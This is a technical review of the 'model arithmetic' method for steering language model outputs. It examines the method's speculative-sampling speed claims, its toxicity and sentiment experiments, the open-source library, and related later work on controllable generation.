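|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 24.9 ms | 22.8 ms |
| $M$ plus one prompted model at 0.5 (five formulas) | 2.00 | 1.03–1.12 | 48.4–49.3 ms | 30.4–33.0 ms |
| $M+0.2M_{\text{formal}}+0.5M_{\text{happy}}+0.05M_{\text{sports}}$ | 4.00 | 1.32 | 97.0 ms | 43.3 ms |
| $M+M_{\text{formal}}+0.1M_{\text{angry}}+0.4M_{\text{sports}}$ | 4.00 | 1.44 | 97.0 ms | 46.1 ms |

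With speculation, the four-model formulas run 2.2 and 2.1 times as fast, a large gain given that the output follows the same distribution. But the table doesn't support the abstract's claim of "only marginal overhead over a single model". The four-model formulas still take 74% and 85% longer per token than one model without speculation, and about twice as long as one model with the same autocompletion. The phrase better describes the number of model calls in the two-model formulas, though even those take 22% to 33% more time.

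Speculative sampling reduces running time less than it reduces the number of model calls because each call takes longer, about 33 milliseconds instead of 24 in the four-model formulas. The extra time presumably comes partly from processing several tokens per call and partly from the bookkeeping around the checks.

Two features of the test probably favor speculative sampling. First, the autocompletion model was trained on Alpaca, the same dataset that supplied the tasks. Second, the time without speculative sampling grows in proportion to the number of models, which suggests that the software ran the prompts one after another. When all the terms use the same model with different prompts, software can instead process the prompts as one batch. On a graphics processor with spare capacity, a batch of four usually takes much less than four times as long as a single prompt. The table doesn't include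 timings for batched prompts. Batching would help less on a busy server that already fills its batches with other users' requests.

### Why stronger steering is slower

A stronger term moves the full formula further from the drafts, so more of them fail. In the invented fairy-tale distribution, where the child instruction raises "unicorn" from 0.25 to 0.7, drafts from $M$ pass about 97% of the time for $M+0.1M_{\text{child}}$ and 78% of the time for $M+M_{\text{child}}$. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that, in real text, formulas of the form $M+\lambda M_a$ took more calls per token as $\lambda$ increased from 0.1 to 1.

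The speed tests use only positive coefficients, several of them small, so they don't cover subtraction, which is central to the toxicity experiments. In the rude-message example, subtracting the toxic model at a strength of 0.6 lowered acceptance to 65%. The union formula kept it at 80%, even at a strength of 0.96. This formula lowers the probability of only those tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely, so drafts of all other tokens always pass. However high the strength, acceptance can't fall below the total probability that $M$ gives to those other tokens. The definitions therefore suggest that the union operator may make strong steering faster as well as gentler, but the experiments don't time it.

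### Later work on combined models

*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) develops the same basic idea for ensembles, in which several models jointly choose each token. Its two models take turns. When one accepts all of the other's draft tokens, it adds a token of its own, which the other checks in the next round. Dekoninck and colleagues' algorithm already does something similar with its extra token, but Fu and colleagues analyse the effect on speed and show that, with suitable draft lengths, alternating should never be slower than running both models for every token.

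The tests covered code, mathematics, general knowledge and summaries. The method ran 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast as a standard ensemble. The fixed arrangement, in which one model always drafts for the whole ensemble, was sometimes slower than decoding without speculation. With three models of equal size, it ran at 0.92 to 0.98 times the standard speed, while the alternating method ran at 1.27 to 1.85 times.

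When an ensemble averages probabilities, the acceptance rate is at least the drafter's weight in the average, so with two equally weighted models at least half of the drafted tokens are accepted. This part of the theory doesn't carry over to model arithmetic, which averages logarithms. Suppose each of two models gives 98% probability to a token to which the other gives almost none, and both give 2% to a third token. Combining them with model arithmetic puts nearly all the probability on the third token, so about 98% of the drafted tokens are rejected. Two versions of one model with different system prompts will rarely differ that much, which may be why the Llama-2 formulas sped up so well.

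Fu and colleagues also provide some evidence on subtraction. They tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small model's scores from a large model's, with the small model generating the drafts. This was faster than the standard method at the usual weight of 0.1. The speedup shrank as they raised the weight to 0.5, for the reason given above, but never disappeared. These weights are lower than the 0.6 used in the paper's subtraction baseline for toxicity.

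All of these methods require the models to split text into tokens in the same way. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) shows how combining models can fail when they don't. One model may split "Sofia" into pieces beginning with "So", while another encodes the name only as a single token. If the ensemble picks "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment it would never have produced, and its next prediction may be nonsense. When two models that scored 72.4% and 74.8% on a set of mathematics problems were combined at every token, the score fell to 59.6%.

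The SAFE method has the best model draft a stretch of text, which the other models split into tokens in their own way. It combines the models only where the token boundaries match and the drafted token isn't a clear choice. That raised the score to 77.6%. But SAFE selects the most probable token instead of sampling from the combined distribution, so it can't simply replace the exact procedure in model arithmetic.

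Another line of work only approximates the target distribution, in exchange for more flexible drafting. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) takes drafts from several models, such as one trained on mathematics and one on code, and weights the samples to correct for which model they came from. No single drafter has to cover everything the target model might write, as long as the drafters cover it together.

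### The library

Dekoninck and colleagues released their software as an open-source Python library. A formula in the code looks much like one on paper:

```python
child = PromptedLLM("You are a child.", prompt_template=template)
adult = PromptedLLM("You are an adult.", prompt_template=template,
                    speculative_factor=4)

formula = child - 0.6 * adult
ma = ModelArithmetic(formula,
                     default_model="meta-llama/Llama-2-13b-chat-hf")
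ma.generate_text("Write a one-sentence fairy tale.",
                 do_speculation=True)
```

Here `template` is a short function that formats the instruction and the request for the model. The child model runs for every token, and the subtracted adult model runs after every four tokens. Swapping their roles would make little sense, since $-0.6M_{\text{adult}}$ has a negative total weight and doesn't define a distribution to draft from.

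Both terms use the default model, but a user can choose another for any term if it has the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The software adds the scores for each token, so the models need a common list of tokens. A classifier term takes the name of a classifier and the number of candidate tokens to rate. The library's formality example rates 50 and leaves the user's request out of the classifier's input, so that only the reply is rated.

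The library also has operators for the union and for "supersede". Another operator, `TopPTopK`, restricts the output to one model's most likely tokens. For example, `TopPTopK(model1, top_k=10) + model2` lets `model2` influence the choice, but only among `model1`'s ten most likely tokens. Users can save formulas, generate several texts at once, and run a formula through the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard collection of benchmarks, as if it were an ordinary model.

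Speculation is the most fragile part. A language model normally caches its computations for the text so far, so it doesn't repeat them at every step. After a rejected draft, the library has to cut this cache back to the last valid token, but different models store it in different ways. If this causes errors, users can turn speculation off by setting `run_eager=True`. The formula then works again, but each model has to be called once for every token.

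Model arithmetic generally needs every model's full next-token distribution, so it is best suited to models whose weights the user can run. For some formulas, an interface that returns only a short list of likely tokens is enough. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada this way, and they could leave out the tokens missing from the list because GPT-3 had a positive weight. When a model is subtracted, the missing tokens matter most. Setting their probabilities to zero in that model would give them all the probability in the combined distribution, and any other value would be a guess with a large effect on the output.

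Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use the same control to produce harmful text, but they believe the benefits outweigh this risk.

Since the paper came out, the developers have fixed bugs in the code and updated it for newer versions of the packages it depends on. The interface has hardly changed, but anyone who wants to reproduce the published numbers should use the separate v1.0 branch. They also need access to OpenAI's models and to Perspective API, which scores toxicity, and the developers control neither.

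The developers lost part of the code that prepared the training data for the toxicity classifier. The experiments can still be run from the processed data, which are available for download. Starting from the raw data may give slightly different results for FUDGE and for the formulas that combine a union with a classifier, including those that gave the paper's best results on toxicity.

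## What the experiments show

The main experiment tests whether a formula can make a model reply politely to abuse. Dekoninck and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 toxic messages from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the website 4chan. They used each message as the opening line of a conversation and had the model write the other person's reply, up to about 32 tokens. The models tested, Llama-2-13b, Pythia-12b and MPT-7b, are base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. For $M_{\text{toxic}}$, the researchers began the prompt with a sentence that announced threats, stereotypes and profanity. They then scored the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1 using Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw.

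In the table, "union at 0.96" means $M-0.96\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{toxic}},M)$. Each cell gives the average toxicity and then the perplexity under $M$.

| Method | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0.288 / 13.46 | 0.264 / 22.90 | 0.269 / 19.77 |
| SelfDebias | 0.251 / 15.52 | 0.230 / 27.74 | 0.253 / 22.52 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 / 14.71 | 0.212 / 24.36 | 0.241 / 20.57 |
| PREADD at 0.6 | 0.208 / 12.73 | 0.183 / 32.38 | 0.190 / 23.07 |
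| Union at 0.96 | 0.201 / 11.08 | 0.170 / 22.87 | 0.193 / 19.67 |
| Union at 0.99 | 0.186 / 12.05 | 0.171 / 26.16 | 0.188 / 24.15 |
| Union at 0.96, plus $0.04C$ | 0.172 / 11.40 | 0.148 / 23.93 | 0.174 / 20.33 |
| Union at 0.99, plus $0.01C$ | 0.162 / 12.85 | 0.150 / 28.01 | 0.174 / 24.82 |

On Llama, union at 0.96 lowers toxicity by 30%, or by 40% with the classifier added. PREADD lowers it by 28%. On MPT-7b, PREADD does slightly better than union at 0.96.

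The paper gives no error bars, so the margin of error here is a rough estimate. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) scored about 99,000 prompts with the same API and got a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.22. If the 2,000 replies vary about as much and each average covers all of them, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.014 between two methods. The real margin is probably a little smaller, because every method answers the same messages.

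By this standard, union at 0.96 clearly beats FUDGE and SelfDebias on all three models, but its differences from PREADD (0.007, 0.013 and −0.003) could all be due to chance. Union with the classifier beats PREADD on all three models, clearly on Llama and Pythia but narrowly on MPT-7b.

The better argument for the union operator is that it matches PREADD's toxicity at a lower perplexity. On Pythia, PREADD raises perplexity from 22.90 to 32.38, while union with a coefficient of 0.96 leaves it at 22.87. This fits the theory, in which the union formula penalises only tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely.

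### Missing comparisons

Dekoninck and colleagues never added the classifier to PREADD, so it is hard to tell how much of the best formula's lead comes from the union operator. Adding the classifier to union at 0.96 lowered toxicity by 0.029, 0.022 and 0.019 on the three models. If it lowered PREADD's toxicity by the same amounts, PREADD would score 0.179, 0.161 and 0.171, compared with 0.172, 0.148 and 0.174 for union with the classifier. Perplexity aside, only the Pythia difference would then be worth noticing.

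PREADD also appears at only one strength, so the table doesn't show how low its toxicity would go at a higher perplexity. The results omit DExperts, although the framework can express it. They also omit the simplest alternative, a prompt that asks for a non-toxic conversation, even though the appendix gives the wording of such a prompt.

Union alone doesn't beat FUDGE on the two smaller GPT-2 models. On the smallest, union has a toxicity score of 0.28 and FUDGE 0.27. On the next size up, both score 0.27, although the appendix describes union as better than all earlier methods on every model but the smallest. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that very small models don't understand the toxic prompt well enough for subtracting it to help much. Union does better than FUDGE on the two larger sizes, and union with a classifier has the lowest toxicity on all four.

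### GPT-4 as a judge

Dekoninck and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare pairs of replies. They gave it the original message and two replies in random order, and it chose the reply that was better at being non-toxic and relevant, or neither.

| Comparison with PREADD | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union at 0.96: wins / losses | 40% / 38% | 41% / 33% | 41% / 32% |
| Union at 0.96, plus $0.04C$: wins / losses | 43% / 35% | 41% / 32% | 42% / 34% |

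If GPT-4 judged all 2,000 pairs, a lead under about four percentage points could be chance. Union alone therefore ties with PREADD on Llama and has a real but modest lead on the other two models.

The second row is more puzzling, because adding the classifier on Pythia and MPT-7b clearly improved the Perspective score but hardly changed GPT-4's preferences. This may be because Dekoninck and colleagues trained the classifier on a dataset of comments from Jigsaw, which also built Perspective API. The classifier may therefore reduce toxicity as Jigsaw defines it, which would affect the API's score more than GPT-4's preferences. FUDGE uses the same classifier, so its Perspective score may benefit too.

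### Reversing the sentiment of film reviews

The second task follows a design by Pei and colleagues. The models received the first 32 tokens of 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive film reviews and had to continue each with the opposite sentiment. For a negative review, the formula was $M_{\text{pos}}-0.96\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{neg}},M_{\text{pos}})$, where $M_{\text{pos}}$ is prompted for a very positive review and $M_{\text{neg}}$ for a very negative one. A sentiment classifier that was not used for steering scored the results. Higher scores are better in this table.

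| Method | To positive: Llama / Pythia / MPT | To negative: Llama / Pythia / MPT |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 0.201 / 0.210 / 0.204 | 0.196 / 0.210 / 0.193 |
| Prompt alone | 0.264 / 0.221 / 0.227 | 0.282 / 0.322 / 0.255 |
| FUDGE | 0.328 / 0.308 / 0.314 | 0.379 / 0.420 / 0.360 |
| PREADD | 0.398 / 0.353 / 0.322 | 0.454 / 0.507 / 0.421 |
| Union | 0.393 / 0.337 / 0.375 | 0.469 / 0.471 / 0.422 |
| Union plus $0.04C$ | 0.466 / 0.416 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.544 / 0.509 |

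The table contradicts the appendix's statement that union "significantly outperforms all baselines" here. Union on its own trails PREADD on Llama and Pythia when the target is positive, and on Pythia when it is negative. A gap of more than 0.044 would be unlikely to arise by chance, even if the scores varied as widely as possible. Union on its own beats PREADD by that much only once, on MPT-7b with a positive target.

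Union with the classifier scores best in all six comparisons and beats PREADD by more than 0.06 in five of them. This is good evidence for the combined formula, especially since the researchers reused the strengths from the toxicity task. But the results again don't include PREADD with a classifier.

GPT-4 chose union's output over PREADD's more often in all six comparisons, by 6 to 10 points for positive targets and 1 to 3 for negative ones. With 1,000 pairs, the smaller leads could be due to chance. The combined formula led by 5 to 17 points.

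### Turning attributes up and down

A good fixed setting is enough to reduce toxicity. To test gradual control, Dekoninck and colleagues gave Llama-2-13b-Chat 1,000 tasks from Alpaca and varied one coefficient at a time while keeping the others at 1. One formula combined happiness, simplicity and sports. The other combined formality, simplicity and educational content, using a classifier for educational content.

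Every attribute except sports increased almost linearly with its effective weight. Sports increased markedly only above an effective weight of 1, and then exceeded the level reached with a sports prompt alone. For example, the output at the highest setting described chicken soup as having "the flavor of a slam dunk".

The sports part of the formula has an unusual form:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{helpful}},M_{\text{sports}})+(1-\lambda)M_{\text{helpful}}$$

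Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the late rise to the second coefficient, which becomes negative and pushes the output away from ordinary helpful answers. But it becomes negative as soon as $\lambda$ passes 1, which is an effective weight of only one third because the happy and simple terms bring the formula's total weight to 3.

The theorem suggests a slightly different explanation. For tokens that the sports prompt makes more likely, the formula multiplies the probability by $(M_{\text{sports}}/M_{\text{helpful}})^{\lambda/3}$. At an effective weight of 1 ($\lambda = 3$), the exponent is 1, so sports words get the same boost the prompt itself would give them. At higher weights, the formula exaggerates the prompt's effect, and the boost grows exponentially with $\lambda$.

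Perplexity peaked at 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the ordinary prompts. Dekoninck and colleagues call this only slightly higher, and it amounts to about 0.4 bits more surprise per token. They did notice a fluency problem with the educational classifier at a strength of 12, where invented words occasionally replaced real ones, which a topic classifier isn't designed to penalize.

The evidence is stronger for some attributes than for others. The formality and happiness curves are the most convincing, because the classifiers that measured them were not used for steering. For educational content, the same topic classifier both steered and scored the text, so the curve shows that the method raises that classifier's score, but not necessarily that it makes text more educational. The simplicity score depends only on average word length, so a long, tangled sentence made of short words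 would score well.

The experiment also omits an obvious comparison with a series of prompts written to elicit more and more of each attribute. It includes prompting only as a single reference value per attribute. The results support the claim that formulas offer gradual control, but the claim that prompts can't offer it remains untested.

### What perplexity rewards

The rude-message example shows how perplexity under $M$ favors predictable text. Replies from $M$ itself have a perplexity of 2.80, and the union formula lowers this to 2.42 by removing "idiot". The linear formula $M-0.6M_{\text{toxic}}$ gets the best score, 2.18, by producing "thanks" most of the time.

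So union's perplexity of 11.08 on Llama, well below the plain model's 13.46, shows that its replies keep to more probable words, not that they are more fluent. Pei and colleagues found a starker example when they used GPT-J-6B to turn positive text negative. FUDGE had a perplexity of 24.3 and PREADD 66.9, and they attributed FUDGE's low figures to sampling only from the most likely tokens. High perplexity is easier to interpret, and PREADD's jump to 32.38 on Pythia suggests that it let in some strange words.

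### The end of Perspective API

A toxicity score of 0.2 has no clear meaning either. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the API's scores don't correspond to severity, to how common toxic text is, or to how many people would find a text toxic. A fall in the average from 0.201 to 0.172 could mean that a few vicious replies disappeared or that many replies became slightly milder. Reporting the share of replies above some threshold would have helped to distinguish these cases.

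The API also scores text without its context, which matters for replies to racist messages. "Couldn't agree more" is polite on its own but not as a reply to a racist message. A reply that repeats a slur in order to object to it may score badly, and Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that the API mislabels this kind of counterspeech. GPT-4 was also given the message being answered, so its ratings are a useful complement. Dekoninck and colleagues did not use human raters.

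Jigsaw also retrained the model behind the API without telling users each time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. For one detoxification method published only months earlier, a measure of worst-case toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. These changes shouldn't affect comparisons within the model arithmetic paper if the researchers scored all the replies at about the same time, but the paper's score of 0.172 can't reliably be compared with scores from other papers.

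Nobody will be able to repeat the measurement once the API shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that will happen on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw took new usage requests only until February. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to study how the API behaved, but not to score new replies from a formula.

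### Later comparisons

The paper's spotlight at ICLR reflects the reviewers' judgement, not an independent rerun of the experiments. The closest later comparison is in *Palette of Language Models* (2025), which uses union at 0.96 as a baseline alongside FUDGE, PREADD and SelfDebias, on Llama-2-7b, Pythia-12b and MPT-7b. It criticises model arithmetic for not accounting for overlap between attributes. For example, a "happy" prompt and a "sports" prompt may both make exclamations more likely, so a formula that includes both can produce more excitement than the user wanted. Its own method adjusts the combination to account for this overlap.

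Prompting may work as well as steering in models that follow instructions well. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared prompting with steering methods including FUDGE and DExperts. In its toxicity test, human writing scored best, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with a simple prompt came a very close second. The steering methods improved on ordinary generation but scored worse than both. The study doesn't discuss model arithmetic, and avoiding toxicity doesn't test fine control of an attribute's strength. Still, the base models in model arithmetic's own toxicity and sentiment experiments favour steering because they respond poorly to prompts. In the sentiment test, a prompt alone raised Pythia's positive score only from 0.210 to 0.221. All the models in the model arithmetic paper date from 2023 or earlier, and today's models respond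 to instructions far better.

### Newer methods

Several newer methods vary the steering strength instead of fixing it. *RSA-Control* (Wang, 2025) compares prompts for the wanted and unwanted attribute to estimate how clearly the text so far expresses the wanted one. It then multiplies each token's ordinary probability by that estimate raised to the power $\lambda$. In the notation of model arithmetic this is $M+\lambda C$, where the classifier $C$ is made from prompts instead of training data. The system adjusts $\lambda$ for each token, lowering it where steering already works but makes the text less natural. In tests on GPT-2 models, this gave a better balance between toxicity and perplexity than any fixed strength Wang tried. The method also beat SelfDebias, but the comparison did not include model arithmetic.

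*ECO Decoding* (2025) also varies the strength at each step according to how uncertain the language model and the attribute classifier are. On a dialogue task, this added very little time per token to FUDGE and two similar methods.

*C3TG*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, starts from the same weighted sum of KL divergences as model arithmetic and arrives at the same formula, though only for positive weights. Its inputs are Llama-2 models fine-tuned for particular attributes, which are less convenient than prompts. After generation, classifiers measure each attribute, and another model rewrites the text to correct any that are too weak or too strong. In the paper's worked example, the user wants scores of 0.9 for both joy and courage. The first draft scores 0.60 and 0.50, and three rounds of rewriting bring joy up to its target. With model arithmetic, the user has to make such corrections by changing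 the coefficients and generating again.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) addresses the weakness of choosing one token at a time. It approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model that makes it practical to estimate how likely the rest of the text is to have the attribute. The method uses this estimate when it picks the next token.

In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers set during training. They train models on contrasting styles, take the difference between their weights, and add an adjustable amount of it to a base model. This produces a single model, so generation doesn't require running several prompted models side by side. However, each new style needs training, whereas a new term in model arithmetic may need only a one-sentence prompt.
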